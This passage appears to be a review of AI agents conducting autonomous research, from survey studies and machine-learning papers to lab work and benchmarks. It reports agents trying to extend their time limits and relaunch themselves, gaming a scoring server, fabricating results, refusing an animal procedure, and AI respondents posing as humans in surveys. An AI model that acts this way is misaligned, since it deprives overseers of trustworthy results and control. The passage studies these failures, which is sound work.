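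Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", a person who takes responsibility for the AI's contributions. This would give participants and journals someone to hold to account, but the guarantor would still need time and expertise to check the work. The agents in Virtuous Machines wrote an average of 7,696 lines of analysis code per study. Expert readers of the three finished papers found problems, including a preregistered threshold of 70% that one study replaced with 65%, but checking the code is a much bigger job than reading the papers.

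### Programs on recruitment platforms

All three purpose-built systems recruited participants through Prolific's programming interface. So Prolific, unlike the social media sites that blocked the village's agents, in practice accepts a program that acts for a researcher. None of the three systems tested whether it would accept an agent as the researcher, with no person behind the account. A participant who hasn't been paid needs someone to complain to, and the platform needs a customer who can fix the problem.

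### Whether the help should count against the agents

Human researchers don't do everything themselves either. A psychologist may use another lab's memory test, the university's Prolific account and a grant that someone else applied for. A review board approves the study, and a student's supervisor may check the web page before it goes live. We would still say that the psychologist did the research. If an agent had to work without any of this to count as a researcher, it would be held to a standard that people don't meet and rewarded for avoiding oversight.

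Still, a psychologist who borrows a memory test has usually chosen it and worked out whether it suits the question. In Virtuous Machines, people had already made that choice. In AutoCog and Auto-Psych, people made that choice and also decided which parts of the experiment could vary. So none of the three has shown that it can design an instrument from scratch, which the village's agents failed to do.

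In Virtuous Machines, Wehr and colleagues found that a poor question or a conceptual mistake at the start tended to survive several rounds of checking, because later agents built on it instead of correcting it. They conclude that human experts can help most at this early stage. Wehr and colleagues supplied tasks that other researchers had already tested, which removed many of the early mistakes that agents working alone might have made.

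So an agent shouldn't be marked down for needing people to provide approval, accounts, money and replies to participants' messages, but it should be if people chose the task or designed the instrument, because those are part of the research. The final check before launch was oversight if the person only confirmed that the settings matched the approved plan. If they corrected a mistake, they did some of the agent's work.

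### When the participants are AI systems

Language models can also take part in online studies while posing as people. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It kept a consistent identity and remembered its earlier answers. It could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

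In the village's pilot survey, Claude Opus 4.1 treated three agents' answers as data about people. This was a harmless version of this problem because the agents had identified themselves in the group chat, which AI respondents in a real sample wouldn't do.

Common checks are designed to catch careless people, so they are a poor defence against a capable model. Auto-Psych's reference games included two questions with obvious answers, and the researchers excluded the 140 of 1,799 participants who got either wrong. A language model would probably get both right. The coin experiments had no exclusions, although participants needed an approval rate of at least 98% on Prolific to take part.

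*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to take a growing pot of money or pass. The researchers knew of Westwood's work and thought their test of whether participants understood the rules had been a major barrier to bots. That seems optimistic, since language models are good at reading rules and answering questions about them. The researchers admit it is much harder to detect a human participant who asks a chatbot for advice on a second device.

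The damage depends on how the AI respondents answer. If they make up a fifth of the sample in the adviser study and give the same trust ratings whether the adviser sounds confident or hesitant, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.4, and the study needs about 98 people per group instead of 63. If they guess the hypothesis, they can create a false effect. Suppose tone has no effect on people, but a tenth of the respondents are AI systems whose ratings differ by two standard deviations between conditions. The study would show an effect of about 0.2.

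In a closed loop, these answers can also distort later work, because the loop uses them to choose its next theory and experiment. AutoCog's experiments had only 25 participants each. Suppose 60% of people prefer product B in some pair, but five of the 25 participants are AI systems that all choose A. The share choosing B drops to 48%. That 12-point shift is larger than the typical error of AutoCog's best theory in its first human run, so the loop might revise a good theory to fit the AI systems' choices. Nothing suggests that this happened in AutoCog or Auto-Psych, but their published checks would probably not reveal it.

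The match between Auto-Psych's coin results and earlier studies is also less reassuring than it seems, because a language model trained on text about those studies might imitate their participants.

Data collected before capable language models existed offer one good check, because the participants can't have used one. The theory that won AutoCog's first human run passed this check on data from 2014. The diminishing-returns theory hasn't been tested this way, since all the evidence for it comes from people recruited online in the past year or so.

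## Complete research projects without human participants

Some researchers use simulated participants, so they don't have to recruit people, get their consent or pay them. Research on software, chemicals or mice doesn't need human participants either, though animal studies have their own approval rules. If the AI Village's agents failed mainly because they couldn't find and pay people, agents should do much better in these settings. But we should see similar mistakes here if the AI Village's agents failed because they didn't check what they had built.

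### Simulated participants

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, built an early system in which language models act as both the scientist and the participants. They tried it on a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction.

The system writes its hypotheses as a structural causal model, a set of equations for which variables affect which others. For a negotiation, the hypothesis might be that a bigger budget makes a buyer more likely to reach a deal. Based on the equations, the program creates buyers with different budgets, has them bargain with simulated sellers, records who reaches a deal and estimates the effect. Because the conditions come straight from the hypothesis, an agent can't easily leave them out the way the AI Village's agents did.

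The simulations supported only some of the proposed effects. Manning and colleagues also asked the language model to predict the results without running the simulations. It was good at predicting the direction of an effect but unreliable about the size. In the auction, its predictions of the final price were inaccurate, while the simulated bidders came close to what auction theory predicts. The simulation therefore provided information that the model couldn't give when asked directly. But matching the theory doesn't show that the simulated bidders behave like people, who depart from it in some kinds of auction.

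Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human participants in *HumanStudy-Bench*. With the help of social scientists, they picked 12 classic studies from about 100 candidates and rebuilt the original instructions, conditions and statistical tests. A language model extracted the details from each paper and wrote the code, and people checked both. Ten models then took the participants' place under four agent designs, which can give a simulated participant an age, a backstory or a role to play.

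One of the benchmark's two measures is the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. For each set of data, the program calculates Λ, which is how many times likelier the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that the effect exists is π = Λ/(1 + Λ). The agreement score is

A = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

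where πₕ comes from the human data and πₐ from the simulation. The first product is the probability that the effect exists in both, and the second that it exists in neither.

In the study of false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views, the human data leave almost no doubt about the effect, so πₕ is about 1. If a simulation gives a Λ of 0.15, πₐ and the agreement score are both 0.13. (Liu and colleagues give 0.20 for this example, perhaps because their software also allows for effects in the opposite direction.) When the human data are inconclusive, πₕ is 0.5 and the agreement score is 0.5 whatever the simulation's result, so a weak original study doesn't count for or against the model.

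The other measure compares effect sizes. The benchmark uses Lin's concordance coefficient, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when the two sets of effects differ in average or spread. Suppose three effects measure 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations in people and 2, 4 and 6 in a simulation. The correlation is 1 because it ignores scale, although every simulated effect is ten times too big. The concordance coefficient is about 0.03.

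Liu and colleagues found that the simulated participants matched people's results only to a limited and inconsistent extent. The simulated answers tended to pile up at two extremes, whereas human answers cluster around a single peak. Neither larger models nor simple combinations of several models were reliably better. The models' training data probably included descriptions of these 12 studies, since they are famous and other researchers have replicated them, so the match could easily be worse on a new question.

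A study that uses a model to simulate participants can't replace one with people, because it measures how the model responds. Suppose a confident tone raises people's ratings of their trust in an adviser by 0.3 standard deviations, but raises the model's ratings by 0.5. A researcher could simulate 10,000 participants per group and get a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.53. Simulating more participants would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. To correct the estimate, the researcher would need to know how people respond, which requires a study of people.

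The agent design had a large effect on the results in *HumanStudy-Bench*, so a researcher could try several backstories for the agents and keep whichever one supports the hypothesis. Preregistering the backstory would prevent this, though it wouldn't show that the backstory was a good one.

Simulated participants are more useful for testing an instrument before people see it. A trial run with a few dozen of them might have exposed the missing conditions in the AI Village's survey.

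### Papers written by the AI Scientist

Much of machine learning research studies programs, so an agent can run the whole experiment on a computer. The best-known attempt is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners introduced in 2024. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the system generates ideas, writes code to test them, runs the experiments, plots the results and writes a paper with a literature review. An automated reviewer then assesses the paper. People chose the areas of research and supplied starting code.

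The AI Scientist's developers limited each experiment's code to two hours of running time. In one case the experiments took too long, and the AI Scientist tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that made its program launch itself repeatedly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists further weaknesses, including a small number of experiments, visual errors in the papers and code that implements an idea incorrectly. Of these, incorrect code most resembles the AI Village's missing conditions, because in both cases the agent runs a different experiment from the one described and still produces data that look normal.

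Outside researchers found similar problems. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the original system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Coding errors stopped five of its 12 experiments. Some papers contained made-up numerical results, and some still had placeholder text. Each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of a person's time.

A second version had more success. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by this version to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI. They gave one of the three high enough scores for acceptance, and the company then withdrew it, as it had agreed. Passing the workshop's review was a real achievement, but people had selected the three papers from a larger number, and workshops are easier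 to get into than the main conference.

Passing review is also limited evidence that the experiments were sound, because reviewers rarely rerun the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined this second version and another system, Agent Laboratory, for hidden faults such as choosing which result to report after seeing them all. They detected these faults much more effectively from a system's logs and code than from the finished paper.

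Low prices make selective reporting harder to avoid. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Agent Laboratory can produce a project with code and a report for about $2.33, although its designers meant it to assist researchers rather than replace them. An agent that tests 20 useless ideas will probably find one that seems to work by chance, and a reader who sees only the paper on that idea can't tell that the agent tested 19 others.

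### Research with an automatic score

The AI Scientist could finish a paper without finding out whether its idea was any good. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents got a score for every idea. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong AI model on a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

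Anthropic calls the score "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

Here P is the strong model's performance after it learns from the weak one, P_weak is the weak model's performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

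Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers were adjusting earlier methods while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. Still, the agents came up with the ideas, ran the experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next, which is most of a research project.

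*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes what people set up beforehand. They chose the problem and the models, prepared the data, and gave the agents working code for the earlier methods. A separate server held the correct answers and scored the agents' submissions. The agents could also read each other's findings and reuse each other's code.

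People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the researchers' score. Agents did worse when they had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code and test it in that order. Without prescribed steps, an agent could run a small test of a doubtful assumption before running a full experiment.

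This is consistent with the experience with Auto-Psych and AutoCog, where fixed templates helped. Those templates determined what participants saw and what the software recorded, while the workflow set the order in which agents had to think. Like the templates, the scoring server in Anthropic's project ensured that the outcome was measured, but it left the agents free to work however they liked.

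#### How well the methods held up

The agents' best method also worked on tasks they hadn't used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another of their methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the tools it uses to train its commercial models. Performance rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary says this tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method had scored 0.78, so the one that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. Wen and colleagues suspect they set the trial up badly, and they tried only one way of getting the strong model's own judgments.

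The agents also cheated. The scoring server accepted unlimited submissions, so an agent could find the correct answer to a question by submitting its answers twice, changing only that one, and seeing which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On the coding task, where they had to predict whether a program was correct, some ran the program. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher.

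Another trick was to train a model from many random starting points and keep the one that scored highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will be about two and a half standard deviations above the average, even if the method is no better. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block them. The researchers report detecting and disqualifying the cheating entries.

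In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and privacy violations. A monitoring agent read each proposed method before it ran. For each behaviour, Claude found a fix that improved the scores without reducing the abilities that Anthropic measured. The best methods also passed tests that Claude hadn't seen.

On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for methods that six experienced researchers proposed. Claude's lead over a good researcher was smaller than the difference between those averages, because its best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts.

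Anthropic repeated the attempt on a commercial model, with much better results. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's own training, reached 72%. So the earlier failure on Sonnet 4 is weak evidence that agents' methods can't work on large models.

A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. The monitor mostly relied on agents mentioning what they were doing in their reasoning, so it would have been less likely to catch agents that didn't mention it.

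### Experiments in laboratories

Laboratory work shares some of the difficulties of studying people. Materials run out, a failed attempt can take days, and somebody has to own the equipment and take responsibility for its safe use. An agent may also do only one part of the work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats proposing an experiment, carrying it out and confirming its result as separate responsibilities.

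Google's Co-Scientist started by proposing hypotheses. Meares (2026), in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, explains that some of its agents suggest hypotheses and others debate them, with one acting as a peer reviewer. In an earlier test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts decided which suggestions to test first and guided the experiments on cancer cells. The results supported some of the suggestions but didn't show that Co-Scientist could run an experiment.

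In August 2026 Google published an extended version that also plans experiments, works with laboratory equipment and writes papers. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that people led the work on materials, collaborated with the system in biology and left computer science entirely to it.

In one materials project, Co-Scientist designed a safer recipe for MXenes, sheet-like materials that chemists usually make with hazardous etching chemicals. Linford's (2026) newsletter *Google's AI Runs Its Own Lab Experiments* reports that human experts carried out the recipe on a semi-automated reactor, so the newsletter's title overstates what the AI did. They produced a layered material that resembles an MXene, but TechFeed notes that nobody has yet confirmed its atomic structure. Reaching this result also took 25 rounds of human feedback, and without a record of that feedback it is hard to know how much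 of the chemistry was the AI's. A separate set of recipes worked better, producing three semiconductor films, each one layer thick, at the first attempt.

In October 2026 another group gave agents more of the research. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory where agents proposed the project, ran calculations on a supercomputer and operated the instruments. Different models filled the roles of principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist and manager. People assembled the apparatus, told the agents what it could do, and set voltage and power limits, which a separate safety agent enforced. The agents' position was similar to that of a new researcher joining a well-equipped laboratory.

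#### A gene therapy in a mouse

Later that month the San Francisco company Exin Therapeutics announced that an agent had injected a gene therapy into a living mouse's brain. The evidence so far comes from an online description by the founder, Gabriel Ocana-Santero. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a detailed account in *Claude给活鼠做了场脑部手术，Opus 5.5却不肯动手* (2026).

The company gave the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a mouse with epilepsy, a list of 19 possible gene-therapy carriers, a home-made motorised rig with a camera, and the goal of reducing seizures. The agent chose a carrier meant to strengthen signals that calm brain activity. It decided to inject the lateral entorhinal cortex, where, according to papers it had read, seizures start before they spread. It rejected a better-known target, the substantia nigra, because results there had been inconsistent and one study had found no protection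 against the type of seizure the agent was trying to prevent.

The agent checked that three papers all measured depth from the brain's surface, as the rig did, and then averaged their coordinates. A human surgeon opened the skull. The agent then moved the needle and injected 250 nanolitres over five minutes, checking 32 camera images for bleeding or leakage. A vet stood by with an emergency stop, and irreversible steps needed a person's approval.

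At one point, after a lost connection, the controller calculated a position 34 millimetres off the bench. The agent suspected a calibration fault and refused to move. The team reset the zero point but got the same numbers, and the agent refused again. People eventually changed the code by hand while the mouse lay anaesthetised. The agent seems to have been right about the fault, unlike the AI Village agents that blamed software for their own misclicks. Its refusal protected the mouse from a wrong movement but could also have prolonged the operation.

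Anthropic's more capable models wouldn't do the job. Opus 5.5 refused as soon as it detected a living organism in the task. Opus 5 rehearsed the whole operation and then declined to start, reasoning that something might cut off its output while the needle was in the brain. Like the CAPTCHAs in the village, these refusals affect what an agent can finish but are weak evidence about its skill as a researcher.

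The mouse recovered from the operation, but its recovery does not show whether the therapy works. EconoTimes' *Exin Compares Three AI-Guided Gene-Therapy Procedures in Mice* (2026) reports that three models each directed an injection in a different mouse, that checks on behaviour and brain activity would take several weeks, and that the announcement included no measure of seizures. The Dutch site WATTBA, in *AI-agent kiest gentherapie en voert herseninjectie uit bij levende muis* (2026), adds that each model made its own choice of treatment.

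This design can't show which choice was best. If one mouse has fewer seizures afterwards, the reason could be the carrier, the injection site or something about that mouse. Comparing each animal with its own earlier record would help, but seizure frequency varies over time, and the surgery itself might affect it. A proper comparison needs several mice per treatment, assigned at random, and a group that gets an injection without the active gene.

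### Which projects were easier to finish

An agent that learns from its mistakes gets far fewer chances to do so when each mistake takes weeks to show up. Each training run in Anthropic's first study took less than two hours, so the agents could soon see whether an idea had worked. An agent working day and night for five days could fit in 60 runs, one after another. In the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, collecting the data for a single study took two weeks. The mouse's brain activity will take several weeks to measure.

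*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) also contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and the search for better programs. In those fields, checking a candidate takes very little time or money, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often answers only part of the question. Studies of people have the same problem, although online experiments are quicker than most biomedical ones.

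*LabApprentice* (2026) tries to provide faster feedback in a chemistry laboratory. After each step, the agent records what it thinks has happened, and a reading from a balance, camera or other instrument confirms or contradicts that record. For example, if the agent wrongly believes that it has added a gram of powder, the balance can show the error immediately.

An automatic score helps most when it measures exactly what the researchers care about. PGR came close to that, but the agents still found ways to raise it without improving their methods. A study of trust in AI advisers has no obvious score. An agent that tried to maximise the number of responses could do well with a form that had no experimental conditions, and one that tried to get a significant result would have an incentive to keep analysing the data until it found one.

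Prepared equipment matters as much as quick feedback in a laboratory. *LabApprentice* cites a mobile-robot workflow that took people more than a year to develop and debug. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Building Labs* that existing automated laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for. Their system designs the laboratory's layout, robot skills and workflow from a scientific goal, and they tested it by making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. If such systems work more widely, people will have less to prepare.

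An AI model can know the science without being able to use the equipment well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports on tests with atomic-force microscopes, which map a surface by moving a fine probe across it. Models that did well on questions about the subject weren't reliably good at operating the microscope.

Several failures therefore don't depend on human participants. Agents made up results in the AI Scientist's papers and in the AI Village's own study of AI judges, where Gemini submitted scores from a formula. Agents also departed from their plans in the village's survey and in the AI Scientist's code. False promises of payment and confidentiality can occur only in studies with human participants. Stealing test answers requires a test with an answer key, which the village's trust study didn't have.

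The largest difference is that mistakes are harder to correct in a study with people. Anthropic could throw out a cheating entry and let the agents continue, but nobody could repair the trust study once all 39 people had answered.

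## Controlled tests of research skills and measured use inside AI companies

The projects described so far are hard to compare because each had different tasks, tools and human help. A controlled test gives every agent the same task and resources, repeats the task, and scores the results, often against those of people who did the same work. It can also measure one skill at a time. After the trust study, Tekofsky concluded that agents could design a good experiment but not carry one out. She based this on a single attempt by 2025 models, and researchers have since tested newer models on design and execution separately.

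### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments when another agent does the coding. Its eight AI research tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours on one AI processor. It receives a score on practice data after each submission, but its final score comes from hidden test data.

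Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coding agent and budget. Each first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = C_expert / C_model

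Here C_expert and C_model are the processor hours that the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of whichever did worse, and count its whole budget as the hours it needed. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 processor hours and the model reaches that score in 20, M is 2. They combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1.

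The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the models' speed at reaching a good result has improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

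They also haven't produced new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the models did no worse than people in this respect. The lack of new ideas may have more to do with the limit of 40 hours of processor time.

Cheating was less of a problem than in Anthropic's project with nine copies of Claude. An auditing agent found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the four newest leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

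#### When the score is hidden

A researcher studying trust has no practice score that shows whether the last change helped. To see how much the models relied on such scores, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the practice data and the scoring method on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts they were measured against had seen their own scores.

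A real drop would make sense, though, because the models now had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0 often put together test questions from public datasets, chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score badly. A psychologist choosing a measure of trust faces a harder version of this problem, because there is no hidden score to check the measure against.

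Choosing experiments well also depends on predicting their results, since there is little reason to run an experiment if its outcome is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and divided each error by the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. Models typically have an error of around 0.4, about halfway between these two figures.

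### Choosing a question and a design

Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing, which they didn't have to do in *TasteVal*. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs in the final test. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing because the margin of error with 92 pairs is about 10 percentage points.

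In political science, models are now good at designing studies, but it isn't clear that they are good at choosing research questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which was which.

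The graders preferred GPT-4's design only 9% of the time. But from January 2026, almost all the leading models beat Snyder's designs. They had learned to look for natural experiments, which are events that happen to expose some people or places to a change but not similar ones.

That comparison favours the models in two ways. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could propose methods that became common only later. Snyder also had to carry out his designs with the data available to him, whereas nobody carried out the models' proposals.

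The graders rated the models' questions as less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were good, and Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality in political science is a meaningful target at all. If it isn't, a model can't easily learn to meet it, and the models' low marks are weak evidence of poor judgment.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. This task is closer to building a research instrument. Like a survey, an evaluation needs questions that capture what the researcher wants to know and a sound way to score the answers. But METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and probably wanted more than a working survey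 with two conditions.

### Carrying out the experiment

A test called AutoExperiment measured whether agents could implement a study that somebody else had designed. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, took four machine-learning papers whose results other researchers had already replicated and removed 85 functions, or self-contained pieces of code, from their published programs. An agent had to rewrite the missing code and run the experiment, and it passed if it got the paper's results. The best agent passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two.

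Even that test gave agents more guidance than they would have in their own study. The instructions named the missing function and the command that ran the experiment, and the program stopped with an error if the function was still missing.

In spring 2026, Ai2 (2026), a research institute in Seattle, published new results for AstaBench, its collection of scientific research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 58.0%, at an average cost of $3.54 per problem. The best scores for writing and running code had risen substantially in a year, but progress in the other categories was uneven. These figures can't be compared directly with AutoExperiment's because the tasks are different.

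EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that in a more recent test, Opus 5.5 beat experts' own programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a program that already worked, and hidden tests then scored the result. The agents therefore didn't have to notice that an essential part was missing.

### Judging what the data show

Agents can also do much of the routine work of analysing social-science data. In January 2026 Hall explored whether AI could collect data, run the analyses and write an academic paper. This seemed a big deal to him then, but by November the same task felt "almost trivial". It was one contained task, so it can't show how often agents make mistakes in analyses like this.

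*TasteVal* gives some evidence on a harder part of analysis, which is deciding whether a difference is real. Training an AI model involves chance, so the same method gives a slightly different score each time. If a method scores 70.1 on one run and 70.9 on the next, a variant that scores 71.2 may not be an improvement. The experts with the strongest results measured this variation in their first experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

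This weakness would matter more in a study of people, because the agent would have to recruit another sample to check a result, rather than rerun a program overnight.

A model's research habits may depend partly on how much it thinks. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 had to generate at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. Under this rule, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

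### How long a task an agent can complete

A study takes many steps, so an agent must be able to complete long tasks as well as individual steps. METR measures this ability with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends working. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it after working all day.

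To estimate a horizon, METR first times people on a large set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a logistic curve, which gives a model's probability of success for tasks of any length. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person about seven hours, and 90% of those that take three.

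o3, which was later one of the agents in the trust study, had a horizon of around 110 minutes in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

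The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. METR treats the time a task takes people as exactly known, although only a few people may have tried it and some may have failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

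The 27-hour figure comes largely from software tasks with answers that a program can check. It may not apply to building the survey that the trust study needed, even though a competent researcher could make a simple version in an afternoon. The models METR tested did worse at work that calls for judgment. They failed to design a useful evaluation and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America.

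### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies can also observe agents doing real work rather than tests. In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI (2026) estimates that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights how much success depends on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models (inference).

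These figures depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers keep the hardest work for themselves, the success rate will be higher than it would be across all research. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

A reported success rate also depends on how a company counts uncertain outcomes. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in OpenAI's previous report, from September, left them out. If agents succeed at 50 tasks, fail at 30 and have uncertain outcomes on 20, leaving out the uncertain ones raises the success rate from 50% to 62.5%. According to Fortune (2026), the September report also showed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. People also still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

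According to Google DeepMind figures from October 2026, reported by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The 88% is not a failure rate, because it includes changes where a person corrected one line or told the agent what to build. The 12% of changes that needed no person is lower than OpenAI's 46%, but the two figures measure different things.

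Agents can speed up research without doing whole projects alone. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well. The estimate also covers a company where researchers choose projects and correct agents' mistakes, so it doesn't measure what agents can do alone.

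The agents at these companies also have far better resources than the AI Village agents had. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day.

### Whether agents still design better than they execute

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 4.8 working through its separate coding agent with Opus 4.8 designing the experiments and writing the code itself. The multiplier was 0.84 with the separate agent and 0.80 without it, so combining the jobs made almost no difference. However, the interval for the ratio between the two multipliers, from 0.69 to 1.67, is wide enough to include a considerable loss or gain.

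Opus 4.8 wrote the code in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether it is better at design or at coding. It tests whether parts of a design are lost when it is turned into code, as happened when the trust study's 18 conditions were left out of the survey. Working alone, Opus 4.8 ran about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often. It was also slightly more likely to pursue improvements that were only noise. Its final submission broke the task's rules in one of 48 runs.

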